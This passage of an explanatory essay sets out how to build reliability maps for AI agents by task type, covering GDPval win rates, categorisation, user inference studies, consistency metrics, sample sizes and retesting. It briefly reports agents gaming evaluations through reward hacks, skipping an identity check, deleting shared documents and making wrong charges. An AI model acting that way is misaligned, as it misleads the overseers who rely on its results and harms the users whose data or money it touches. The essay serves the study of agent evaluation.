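If the professional is always right, the model's win-or-tie rate equals p, its success rate. If professionals are right 80% of the time, a model with a 60% success rate wins or ties 68% of its comparisons. If they are right only half the time, the same model wins or ties 80%. Rates for different occupations are therefore comparable only if the professionals in them are right about equally often.

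Someone deciding whether to delegate to a model should look at wins plus ties rather than wins alone. If neither the model nor the professional it was compared with ever made a mistake, the model would never win, and its win rate would be zero. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, shows the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative.

Models have improved quickly on this measure. In the original study, from 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives these later results:

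| Model | GDPval wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Newer models have since come out, and a widely used version of the benchmark no longer uses human performance as its reference point. In June 2026, an update by Artificial Analysis (2026) still set human performance at 1,000 points, with a panel of AI models as judges. The current scale in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each score has a margin of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. On the usual scale, the leader would beat DeepSeek's model in about 82% of comparisons that don't end in a tie. That figure helps users choose a model, but it doesn't help them decide whether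 to read a spreadsheet before sending it to a client.

Even the original GDPval would support only a rough reliability map. The public set has only five tasks per occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine gradings of each model on each task, or 45 per occupation, but grading the same five tasks repeatedly gives little evidence of how the model would do on a sixth. The full set has at least 30 tasks per occupation, though an accountant's 30 tasks may include only a few that resemble a given user's. The graders also agree with one another only 71% of the time.

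Work that loses to an expert's can still be usable. When experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they called it "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29% of ratings, and in 23% they judged it better than the expert's work after all. GPT-5's win rate in the study was 39%. If the other 61% were all losses and the sample was typical, about 18% of its work both lost and was unfit for use. As much as 82% may then have been usable, more than twice the win rate. A user who needs a decent first draft therefore needs a different figure from one who needs work that matches an expert's.

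A win rate doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophic error. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show how badly. If 3% of those losses were catastrophic, the share that the experts found for GPT-5, about one task in 220 would end in catastrophe. If easy failures had disappeared as the model improved and 20% of the remaining losses were catastrophic, it would be about one in 33. With 6,000 minutes lost per catastrophe, the average would be 27 minutes per task in the first case and about three hours in the second. Both cases fit a score of 84.9%, and neither includes errors in the work that the graders preferred.

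## Choosing task types that users can recognise

An accurate success rate can still mislead readers, because it averages over all the tasks in a category. In an invented example, a map shows 80% for "spreadsheet work". Three quarters of the tasks are simple, such as adding up a column, and the agent gets 95% of them right. The rest involve matching records across several files, and it gets 35% of those right. The average is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%.

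An accountant who only matches records sees the 80% success rate. If each error wastes an hour, 80% is just above the 79% threshold for accepting work unchecked, so the accountant stops checking. But the true success rate for matching records is 35%, so accepting the work loses an average of 39 minutes per task, while checking it would lose 28.

The same figure misleads a colleague who only adds up columns, but in the other direction. If an error would waste ten hours of this person's time, an 80% success rate would justify spending 30 minutes doing the sums by hand. But the true rate for sums is 95%, so delegating them and checking the result would take 12 minutes on average.

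### What makes a category useful

The agent's success should differ more between categories than within them, and users should be able to tell which category a task belongs to before they delegate it. Statisticians would put the first condition in terms of variance. If each task has its own probability of success, then

variance across all tasks = variance between category averages + average variance within categories

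In the spreadsheet example, the probabilities have a standard deviation of 26 points, which a single cell hides. Splitting the cell into "one sheet" and "several files" shows users that variation. But a split is worth making only if it changes what somebody does. Dividing a 95% cell into 94% and 96% would rarely change a decision, and every split leaves fewer test results in each cell.

The second condition is easier to neglect. Suppose users misclassify a fifth of each kind of spreadsheet task. The agent then succeeds on 90% of the tasks they call "one sheet" and 61% of those they call "several files", so they experience a gap of about 30 points instead of the 60 shown on the map.

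Even so, the split helps. If each error loses the user an hour, splitting the cell saves 155 minutes per 100 tasks compared with accepting every result in the single cell. Perfect sorting would save 265 minutes. The saving disappears only when users misplace about 48% of the tasks, which is little better than sorting at random. A map's designer could also ask users to sort the test tasks and calculate each cell's rate from their sorting instead of an expert's. The map would then show 90% and 61%, the rates those users will get.

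A category's name should also make clear what the figure covers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. A user who reads "Spreadsheets, 80%" can't tell whether a badly formatted total counts as a failure or whether the test files were tidy.

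### Topic, occupation or difficulty

Embedding clusters, such as Gu's 30, are easy to produce and reflect real requests. But they group requests by wording, so "add up these figures" may fall in the same cluster as "add up these figures from all twelve branches". The clusters' boundaries are also hard to describe. Users can't tell from a list of frequent words such as "table, column, total" whether their own task belongs there.

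Occupational task lists use names that workers already know, such as "prepare the monthly accounts", so workers can easily find the type that matches their task. But one job title covers both easy and hard tasks. In GDPval, which is organised by occupation, models did worse on longer tasks, and an average score across accountants' tasks hides that difference.

Categories based on difficulty address this directly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales, most running from 0 to 5 or more. Some scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and others cover the knowledge a question needs. One measures volume, because getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right.

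They then used the ratings, along with a measure of how hard each question was to answer correctly by guessing, to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random predictions score 0.5, as does predicting the model's average success rate for every question.

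| Basis of the prediction | AUROC on familiar tasks | AUROC on tasks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Embeddings of the question's text | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Language model trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Difficulty ratings have a small advantage on familiar tasks and a larger one over embeddings on new tasks, which matter more to someone deciding what to delegate next. When the researchers held back whole benchmarks, the ratings' score fell to 0.75. The comparison is somewhat unfair to embeddings because it used an older method that averages the vectors of individual words. Gu's method might do better. Also, few of the questions resembled an agent's work.

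Users won't rate a request on 18 scales before delegating it. Software could do the rating and show a single estimate for the task, which would remove the need for categories but leave users with no rule to remember. The alternative is to choose one or two features that users can see in advance. They can see how many files are attached, but often can't tell how many tools the agent will need until it has started. Ambiguity is even harder for them to judge, because they already know what they meant by the request.

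A workable compromise is to give each task type a familiar name and one visible sign of difficulty, such as "matching records, two files" and "matching records, three or more". Tolan and colleagues had already connected the two approaches by using a rubric to mark which abilities people need for tasks listed in worker surveys and occupational databases. Zhou and colleagues later built their scales on that rubric.

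### What people infer from a single answer

No map covers every task, so users will also have to guess how well an agent will do on tasks the map leaves out. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

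For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore steered later rounds towards pairs likely to change it, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise. BERT reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right. People evidently generalise in consistent ways. BERT also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

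The way users generalise from one task to another can make a more capable model do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user quickly learns the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. After seeing the second model solve a hard calculus problem, the same user assumes it can do all mathematics. If the user gives it all three kinds of problem equally often, it gets a third of them wrong. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm those errors do, since the second model also solves problems that the first can't.

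To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared BERT's estimates of people's confidence with the actual answers of eight models. If b is a person's confidence that the model will answer a question correctly, the score for that question is

b if the model is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong

The weight α reflects how harmful errors are. A person with that weight should use the model when b is above the threshold α/(1 + α). At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the highest average score, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the lowest, 0.466. At 99%, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379.

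The reversal is small. At a 99% threshold, errors count 99 times as much as correct answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. Their estimated confidence on those questions was a little over 60% for both models, and only a point or two higher for GPT-4. That overall level is more worrying than the gap between the two models, because for all eight models people seem to have expected a right answer, more often than not, on questions the model got wrong. The estimates describe people who had seen one answer from an unnamed model, and regular users of current models may judge better.

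Users could not predict some failures from any task category they could recognise. Llama-2 (70B) solved a puzzle about footballers swapping positions and failed an almost identical one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related problem, which Mancoridis and colleagues named "potemkin understanding" in 2025: a model may define a concept such as metaphor correctly and then fail to recognise examples of it, though a user would reasonably put both tasks in the same cell.

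### Why experience doesn't draw the lines

People often assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success had no relation to how hard people found a problem, but participants predicted that it would do worse on the harder ones. For every additional 10% of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate for ChatGPT by about 3 points and their estimate for another person by 6.5.

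Clear labels and practice only partly corrected this. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a blue or green problem to a human or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans got 78% of the blue problems right and 23% of the green ones, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best plan was to use humans for blue and the AI for green. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on that plan and 34% gave every problem to the AI. When it appeared as a plain "black box", 73% settled on the best plan and 15% gave every problem to the AI. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

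The coloured problems also show a limit of the variance condition. The AI's success rate was the same for both colours, so a designer who looked only at the AI would merge them into one cell. But the human success rates were far apart, so the right decision differed too. Two kinds of task may be worth keeping separate if users' own skill differs sharply between them, even if the agent does equally well on both.

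People's beliefs about an assistant's accuracy also carry over from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates by about half as much as Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating probabilities) requires.

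Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between tasks as irrational. This seems too strict, because participants used one assistant throughout, and an assistant that is good at one thing is often good at others. But participants' beliefs moved only slowly towards the true rates, even though they saw the correct answer after every round, which real users seldom do. A map can give users these rates before they have had time to learn them from experience.

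### Errors that follow a simple rule

An AI's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to find out which boundaries people can learn. Objects moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for asking a computer instead. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning where Marvin failed.

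Players earned more when the AI's errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, and less when the objects had more visible features. Even a simple category can be hard to find. The AI, Marvin, failed on all small circles, but one player first suspected only the red ones, then learned about the blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to see that colour didn't matter.

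Marvin's failures were much harder to learn when the pattern had exceptions. When Marvin failed on most objects of one kind and never on others, players improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of one kind and 15% of the rest, they made the right choice only about half the time and hardly improved. Accepting Marvin's answers on the more reliable kind still earned money, but only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so players got weak and often discouraging evidence. LLM agents also usually make some errors in every category. This is a good argument for maps, which can draw on far more attempts than one person sees.

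Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can produce different results once people work with them, and that a slightly less accurate system with simpler errors may be the better choice. Their evidence comes from an artificial game with 25 players per condition, and they dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. It still supports a modest rule that a map should use the file count if "three or more files" predicts failure nearly as well as a six-feature formula.

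The rule may not have to match human intuition. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as errors increased. But people who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

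Anthis and colleagues suggest distinguishing how well a pattern of errors matches people's expectations from how clearly people can see it. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, yet people know what to use it for. The two patterns in the experiment were probably about equally easy to see, which might explain why the bids were similar. If so, users would cope with a cell that described a strange weakness, such as failing on short lists and succeeding on long ones, as long as the description was plain. The experiment didn't vary clarity, so this is a conjecture.

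### When an overall score is enough

Measuring every task type separately is wasteful if one overall score would lead to the same decisions. Whether it would depends on where the variation comes from. A standard analysis of variance splits each success rate into parts:

success rate = overall average + agent effect + task effect + agent-task interaction

The agent effect is how much better or worse an agent does across all tasks, and the task effect is how much easier or harder a task is for all agents. The interaction is the difference that remains for a particular agent on a particular task, such as one agent being unusually good at invoices. Gu's regression leaves the interaction out. Measured rates also vary somewhat by chance.

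| Invented case | Agent | Data files | Invoices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | A | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| No interaction | B | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Interaction | A | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Interaction | B | 80% | 50% | 65% |

Without interaction, A scores 10 points higher than B on every type of task, so the averages are enough to choose between them. With interaction, B has the better average, but A is the better choice for data files. In both cases, a person deciding whether to check A's work needs separate figures for each task type, because A does far better on data files than on invoices. A reliability map is therefore useful whenever an agent's performance varies widely between task types, even without interaction.

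Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, measured how much choosing an agent by task improves scores. They used published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated payment, music, notes and other apps. Always using the agent with the best overall record gave an average score of 0.743 out of 1. Using the best agent for each app gave 0.784, and picking the best agent for each task with hindsight gave 0.933. Choosing by app achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. The hindsight figure includes some lucky runs, but the gap suggests that much of the variation lies within apps, so an app's name may be a poor category.

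Even the small gain is partly luck. The calculation picks the best agent for each app and scores it on the same runs, so the gain can't be negative. It also tends to be larger where there are fewer runs:

| AppWorld tasks | Average runs per agent and app | Gain from choosing by app |
|---|---|---|
| Harder test set | 47.5 | 0.010 |
| Standard test set | 24 | 0.041 |
| Standard set, difficulty level 1 | 11.4 | 0.063 |
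| Standard set, difficulty level 2 | 12 | 0.089 |
| Standard set, difficulty level 3 | 9 | 0.059 |

Xia and Wang attribute the pattern to how closely success on one app correlates with success on another. They argue that averaging over difficulty levels hid some of the agents' specialisation. That may be true, but chance would produce a similar pattern, because the best of 14 noisy results is more inflated when each is based on fewer runs. Choosing agents on half the runs and scoring them on the other half would help distinguish the two explanations.

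Their simulations, in which they knew each agent's true ability, show more clearly when separate scores help. If agents are much alike, an overall score is good enough. If agents differ, separate scores work well when each agent has a long record on every skill, but the case is difficult when the records are short.

### Borrowing evidence for thin cells

One remedy for a short record is pooling, which means using an agent's results on related tasks to help estimate a cell with little data. For a cell with one related cell, Xia and Wang's formula amounts to

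estimate = (successes here + β × successes there) / (attempts here + β × attempts there)

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much a related result counts. In a simulation with very different agents, related skills and one attempt per cell, pooling reduced the average shortfall from the best available agent from 0.176 to 0.107. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing a fixed amount made choices worse. Xia and Wang avoid that by borrowing only between skills on which the same agents tend to do well.

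But pooling results across task types, which helps when choosing between agents, can make a reliability map misleading. Suppose an agent has matched records across files 20 times and succeeded 7 times, or 35%. It has also done 300 simple sheets and got 285 right. If the simple sheets are given a weight of β = 0.1, the estimate for matching records is (7 + 28.5) / (20 + 30) = 71%, which is double the observed rate and hides most of the agent's weakness at this task.

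Tasks that need related skills can differ in difficulty. Agents that are good at simple sheets may also be better than others at matching records, even if all of them find it hard. When agents have similar track records, pooling raises all their estimates by about the same amount, so their ranking may not change. For a map, though, it would be safer to borrow only how an agent compares with others. If it beats the average agent by 2 points on simple sheets, it is reasonable to guess at first that it does so on matching records too.

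The danger is greatest when an agent has no direct record. The estimate is then 28.5 / 30 = 95% for any β above zero, because β cancels out. An agent that has never tried matching records would look better than the one that has tried 20 times. In Xia and Wang's test on AppWorld data, an agent with a perfect record on one app and no record on another was chosen for all the second app's tasks, although it couldn't do them. The shortfall rose from zero to 0.94. Someone could exploit this to win work for a bad agent, but it can also happen by accident whenever a new agent or task type arrives.

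Xia and Wang's most effective safeguard was to borrow attempts for a cell only if it had at least one direct attempt. One is too few for a map that people use to decide what to leave unchecked. If the agent fails its only attempt at matching records, the formula still gives 28.5 / 31, or 92%. The map should show "not enough tests" for a cell until its direct attempts outweigh the borrowed ones.

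## Measuring an agent's reliability on each task type

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody can yet calculate this probability for an AI agent as a whole, because the agent may encounter any request, web page or tool, and researchers don't agree on what counts as a failure. A single cell is easier to measure because the evaluator can list the tasks it covers, define failure for them and test one fixed version of the agent.

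### Setting up the test

If an office wants a reliability figure for "matching records, three or more files", the tester should draw tasks at random from all the jobs of this kind that staff have had in recent months, including the ones they did by hand. Sampling only delegated tasks would bias the figure, because people who don't trust the agent with messy files won't have given it any. The bias would grow once the office had a map, because users would delegate only the easier jobs of the types where the map showed low reliability.

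In real work, an agent's success rate can vary widely between task types. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) how coding agents perform in its own research. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Without human help, they finished 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours.

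The tester should write the rule for success before seeing any results. For matching records, the rule might require the agent to match every record correctly and leave the source files unchanged. A correct final answer isn't always enough. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. This caller is genuine, but a fraudster with a booking reference could change someone else's booking the same way.

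The answer key needs checking too. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with and without the 24 of its 50 airline tasks in which other researchers had found errors. The agents' accuracy was higher without those tasks. Their stated confidence also matched their results better, because the faulty key had counted some confident, correct answers as wrong.

The agent under test should have the same model, instructions, tools and permissions as the one staff use, but should work on copies of the files so that its mistakes do no damage. It should also attempt each task several times. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses six runs per task for its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff then look for runs that exhausted their budget and for reward hacks, in which an agent gets credit without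 properly doing the task.

For each failure, the tester should record how long it would take to fix and whether a user would notice it. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that each succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents.

Testers are bad judges of what a user would notice, since they have the answer key. They can mix failed results with correct ones and have ordinary users check each one in the few minutes they would usually take. The share of errors that users find estimates d in the acceptance rule, and the share of correct results they reject is the false-alarm rate. Cells with high success rates have few failures to use. A 90% success rate over 60 tasks yields only six failures, so the tester may have to combine failures from several cells. Even then, finding 28 errors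 out of 40 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 55% to 82%.

### What an average hides

Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of their runs. Agent A always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while agent B succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Rabanser and colleagues have a measure called outcome consistency that separates them:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

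Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeed. A task contributes 1 if its runs always end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. Agent A scores 1, and agent B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

The difference matters to someone with a recurring job. If agent A can match one supplier's files, it can do so every month. With agent B, the chance of eight correct months in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. B's errors are easier to catch by running the job twice and comparing the results, though, because both runs go wrong only 1% of the time, while A would repeat its mistake. But A's failures may have a visible cause, such as scanned files, and the tester can then give those files their own cell.

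An agent that always fails also scores 1, so outcome consistency means little without the success rate. Outcome consistency is also overestimated when there are few runs. For a task with success probability p and K runs, the average excess is 4p(1 − p)/K. With one run per task, every agent scores 1, and with five, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, agent B would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

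Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures that Rabanser and colleagues propose. They group the measures under four headings taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to measure more than average performance.

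| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way | average of (2p − 1)² |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with reworded requests, failing tools and changed formats | accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations |

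In the third row, c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose two agents each get 70% of code reviews right. The first always reports 70% confidence and scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79. The second reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, and scores 0.97. A user can tell which reviews to check from the second agent's confidence, but not from a cell's success rate.

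The safety formula gives each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a serious violation in 1%. The most severe violations count only four times as much as the least severe, although deleting a database may do thousands of times as much harm as misfiling a document. A map should therefore list serious failures separately. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, so that good results on those dimensions can't hide a rare catastrophe.

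They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web research and handling files, and the 26 valid tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed the format of the data.

Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Most handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Safety improved, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The models' confidence also came closer to their success rates on average. On GAIA, however,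 they became no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the latest models did this worse than earlier ones.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how reliability is calculated. Outcome consistency treats success and failure alike, so an agent whose success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90% scores 0.64 both before and after, and zero when it passes 50%. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to do a task, but small models might also be consistent because they fail consistently. The overall score also rewards agents for taking the same steps and using the same resources each time. An auditor may care about that, but a user deciding whether to accept a spreadsheet mostly doesn't.

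Two agents with the same accuracy can need very different handling, as A and B do, so reliability needs its own measurement while models still make mistakes. Some people object that a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a model that is always right, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks.

### How many tests a cell needs

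Suppose the office's agent succeeds on 18 of 20 record-matching tasks. The cell would show 90%, but so few tasks leave a wide range of plausible success rates. A standard formula for the range, Wilson's 95% interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96. For 18 out of 20, it runs from about 70% to 97%.

That range includes 79%, the acceptance threshold when a mistake wastes an hour, so the test doesn't show whether users should check the work. If the agent succeeded on 54 out of 60 tasks, the range would be 80% to 95%, just far enough above the threshold to settle the question.

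Showing that an agent meets a higher threshold takes far more evidence. After 20 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 tasks without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Few offices will have that much evidence for one cell. Where a mistake would take ten hours to sort out and the threshold is 99%, they should usually assume the work needs checking.

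These calculations assume independent results, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. The usual correction divides the total number of runs by

1 + (K − 1)ρ

where K is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. In METR's GPT-5 example, ρ is about two thirds if the tasks with mixed results succeed half the time. Running 20 such tasks six times each gives 120 results, but they say as much about the success rate as 28 independent tasks would. Running ten tasks 30 times each without a failure would be weak evidence about an eleventh task. A tester with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on new tasks and repeat each one only often enough to see whether failures are fixed or random.

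On a map with 30 cells, one or two of the 95% intervals will probably exclude the true rate by chance, even if all of them are calculated correctly. The cells with the highest measured rates are also the most likely to be overestimates due to luck, so the tester should retest those before telling anyone to stop checking the agent's work on those tasks.

### What time horizons leave out

Developers and evaluators publish many figures for new models, but few help a user decide whether to check a model's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced one of the best-known figures, METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. The best models then had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving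 rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research have since kept growing fast and become harder to measure.

A 50% success rate is too low to accept work unchecked in any of the examples so far. METR also reports horizons at 80%, but not at 99%. It explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

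An invented case shows how far the horizon may shrink. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. A simple version is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. If a model's horizon is ten hours at 50% and two hours at 80%, this formula puts its 99% horizon at about three minutes. Even that figure would be unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. The simple curve fits badly in just the range where a user might look for near-certain success.

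The horizons are also uncertain. In March, Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's task set contained too few long tasks to estimate it more precisely. Estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in those estimates would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a particular model can do today.

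METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and a program can mark them, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that the companies' horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. The benchmark-based horizons are estimated from a general capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But even a roughly similar gap is a strong reason to test an agent on the office's own files.

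### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency more directly, using questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, arranged in families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions. The lowest-scoring model could solve nearly every family at least once, but only 18.6% of them consistently.

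A user who sends the agent a similar request every week depends on it succeeding consistently. The user's wording will vary, so a tester should reword the request in some of the repeated runs. If the agent succeeds only with the tester's phrasing, the cell for that task type will overstate how reliable the agent is for users.

Kelly and colleagues included an original question only if five models, trying it four times each, made at least one error between them. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes failures more common than they would be in a random sample of equally simple questions, so someone testing a reliability map should avoid it. The exam's questions also require single answers, and the models get no tools, so the exam's percentages aren't a substitute for an agent's success rate on office tasks.

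### Keeping the figures current

A cell describes one version of an agent at one time. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so a figure from last year probably understates what a newer model can do. Reliability on one task type can also fall when the average improves.

How much to retest depends on what has changed:

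| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model | Every cell |
| New standing instructions | A sample from every cell, then all of any cell that moves |
| New or altered tool | Every cell whose tasks use the tool, and a sample from the others |
| New kind of file or request | The affected cells, with freshly drawn tasks |

An agent needs a broad retest after its instructions change, because the models that Rabanser and colleagues studied differed so much in how they handled rewording. Most of those models coped well with altered tools, which partly justifies a narrower retest after a tool change, but the study covered only a few of the changes that agents meet in practice.

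Running the old tasks again gives a more sensitive comparison than drawing new ones. Suppose an agent succeeded on 54 of 60 tasks before an update and succeeds on 47 of 60 afterwards. If the two runs used different tasks, the drop could easily be due to chance. But if they used the same tasks, the tester can look at the ones whose result changed. Suppose eight went from success to failure and one from failure to success. If the update had not changed the agent's reliability, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

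A vendor may change a model without telling anyone, so the tester should also run a small check on a schedule. Suppose the office runs 20 tasks a week from a cell with a 95% success rate and investigates if four or more fail. It would have a false alarm about one week in 60. If the success rate fell to 60%, the office would have a 98% chance of detecting the drop in the first week. If it fell to 85%, the chance would be only about 35%, so the office would still need a full retest now and then.

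Some tasks should be hidden from the people who tune the agent. If they adjust its instructions until it passes the test tasks, the cell will measure its performance on those tasks rather than on new ones. METR keeps some of its tasks private and tests open models only through hosting services that retain no data.

Every cell needs a record of the date, the agent's version, the number of tasks and the rule for success. METR keeps a public log of this kind on its page. In March 2026 it logged the correction of a mistake affecting its measurements, and in May it added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It also kept its original 2025 series available after moving to a larger set of tasks.

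The office should withdraw a figure as soon as it has reason to doubt it, without waiting for a better one. Reasons include a failed weekly check, an error in the answer key, or an untested update. The cell should read "being retested", because users who see the old number will go on relying on it, and some will take time to adjust even after the new one appears. The office should log the old figure with the reason for its removal, so that anyone who left work unchecked because of it can go back and check it.

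## Showing the map: what experiments with users found

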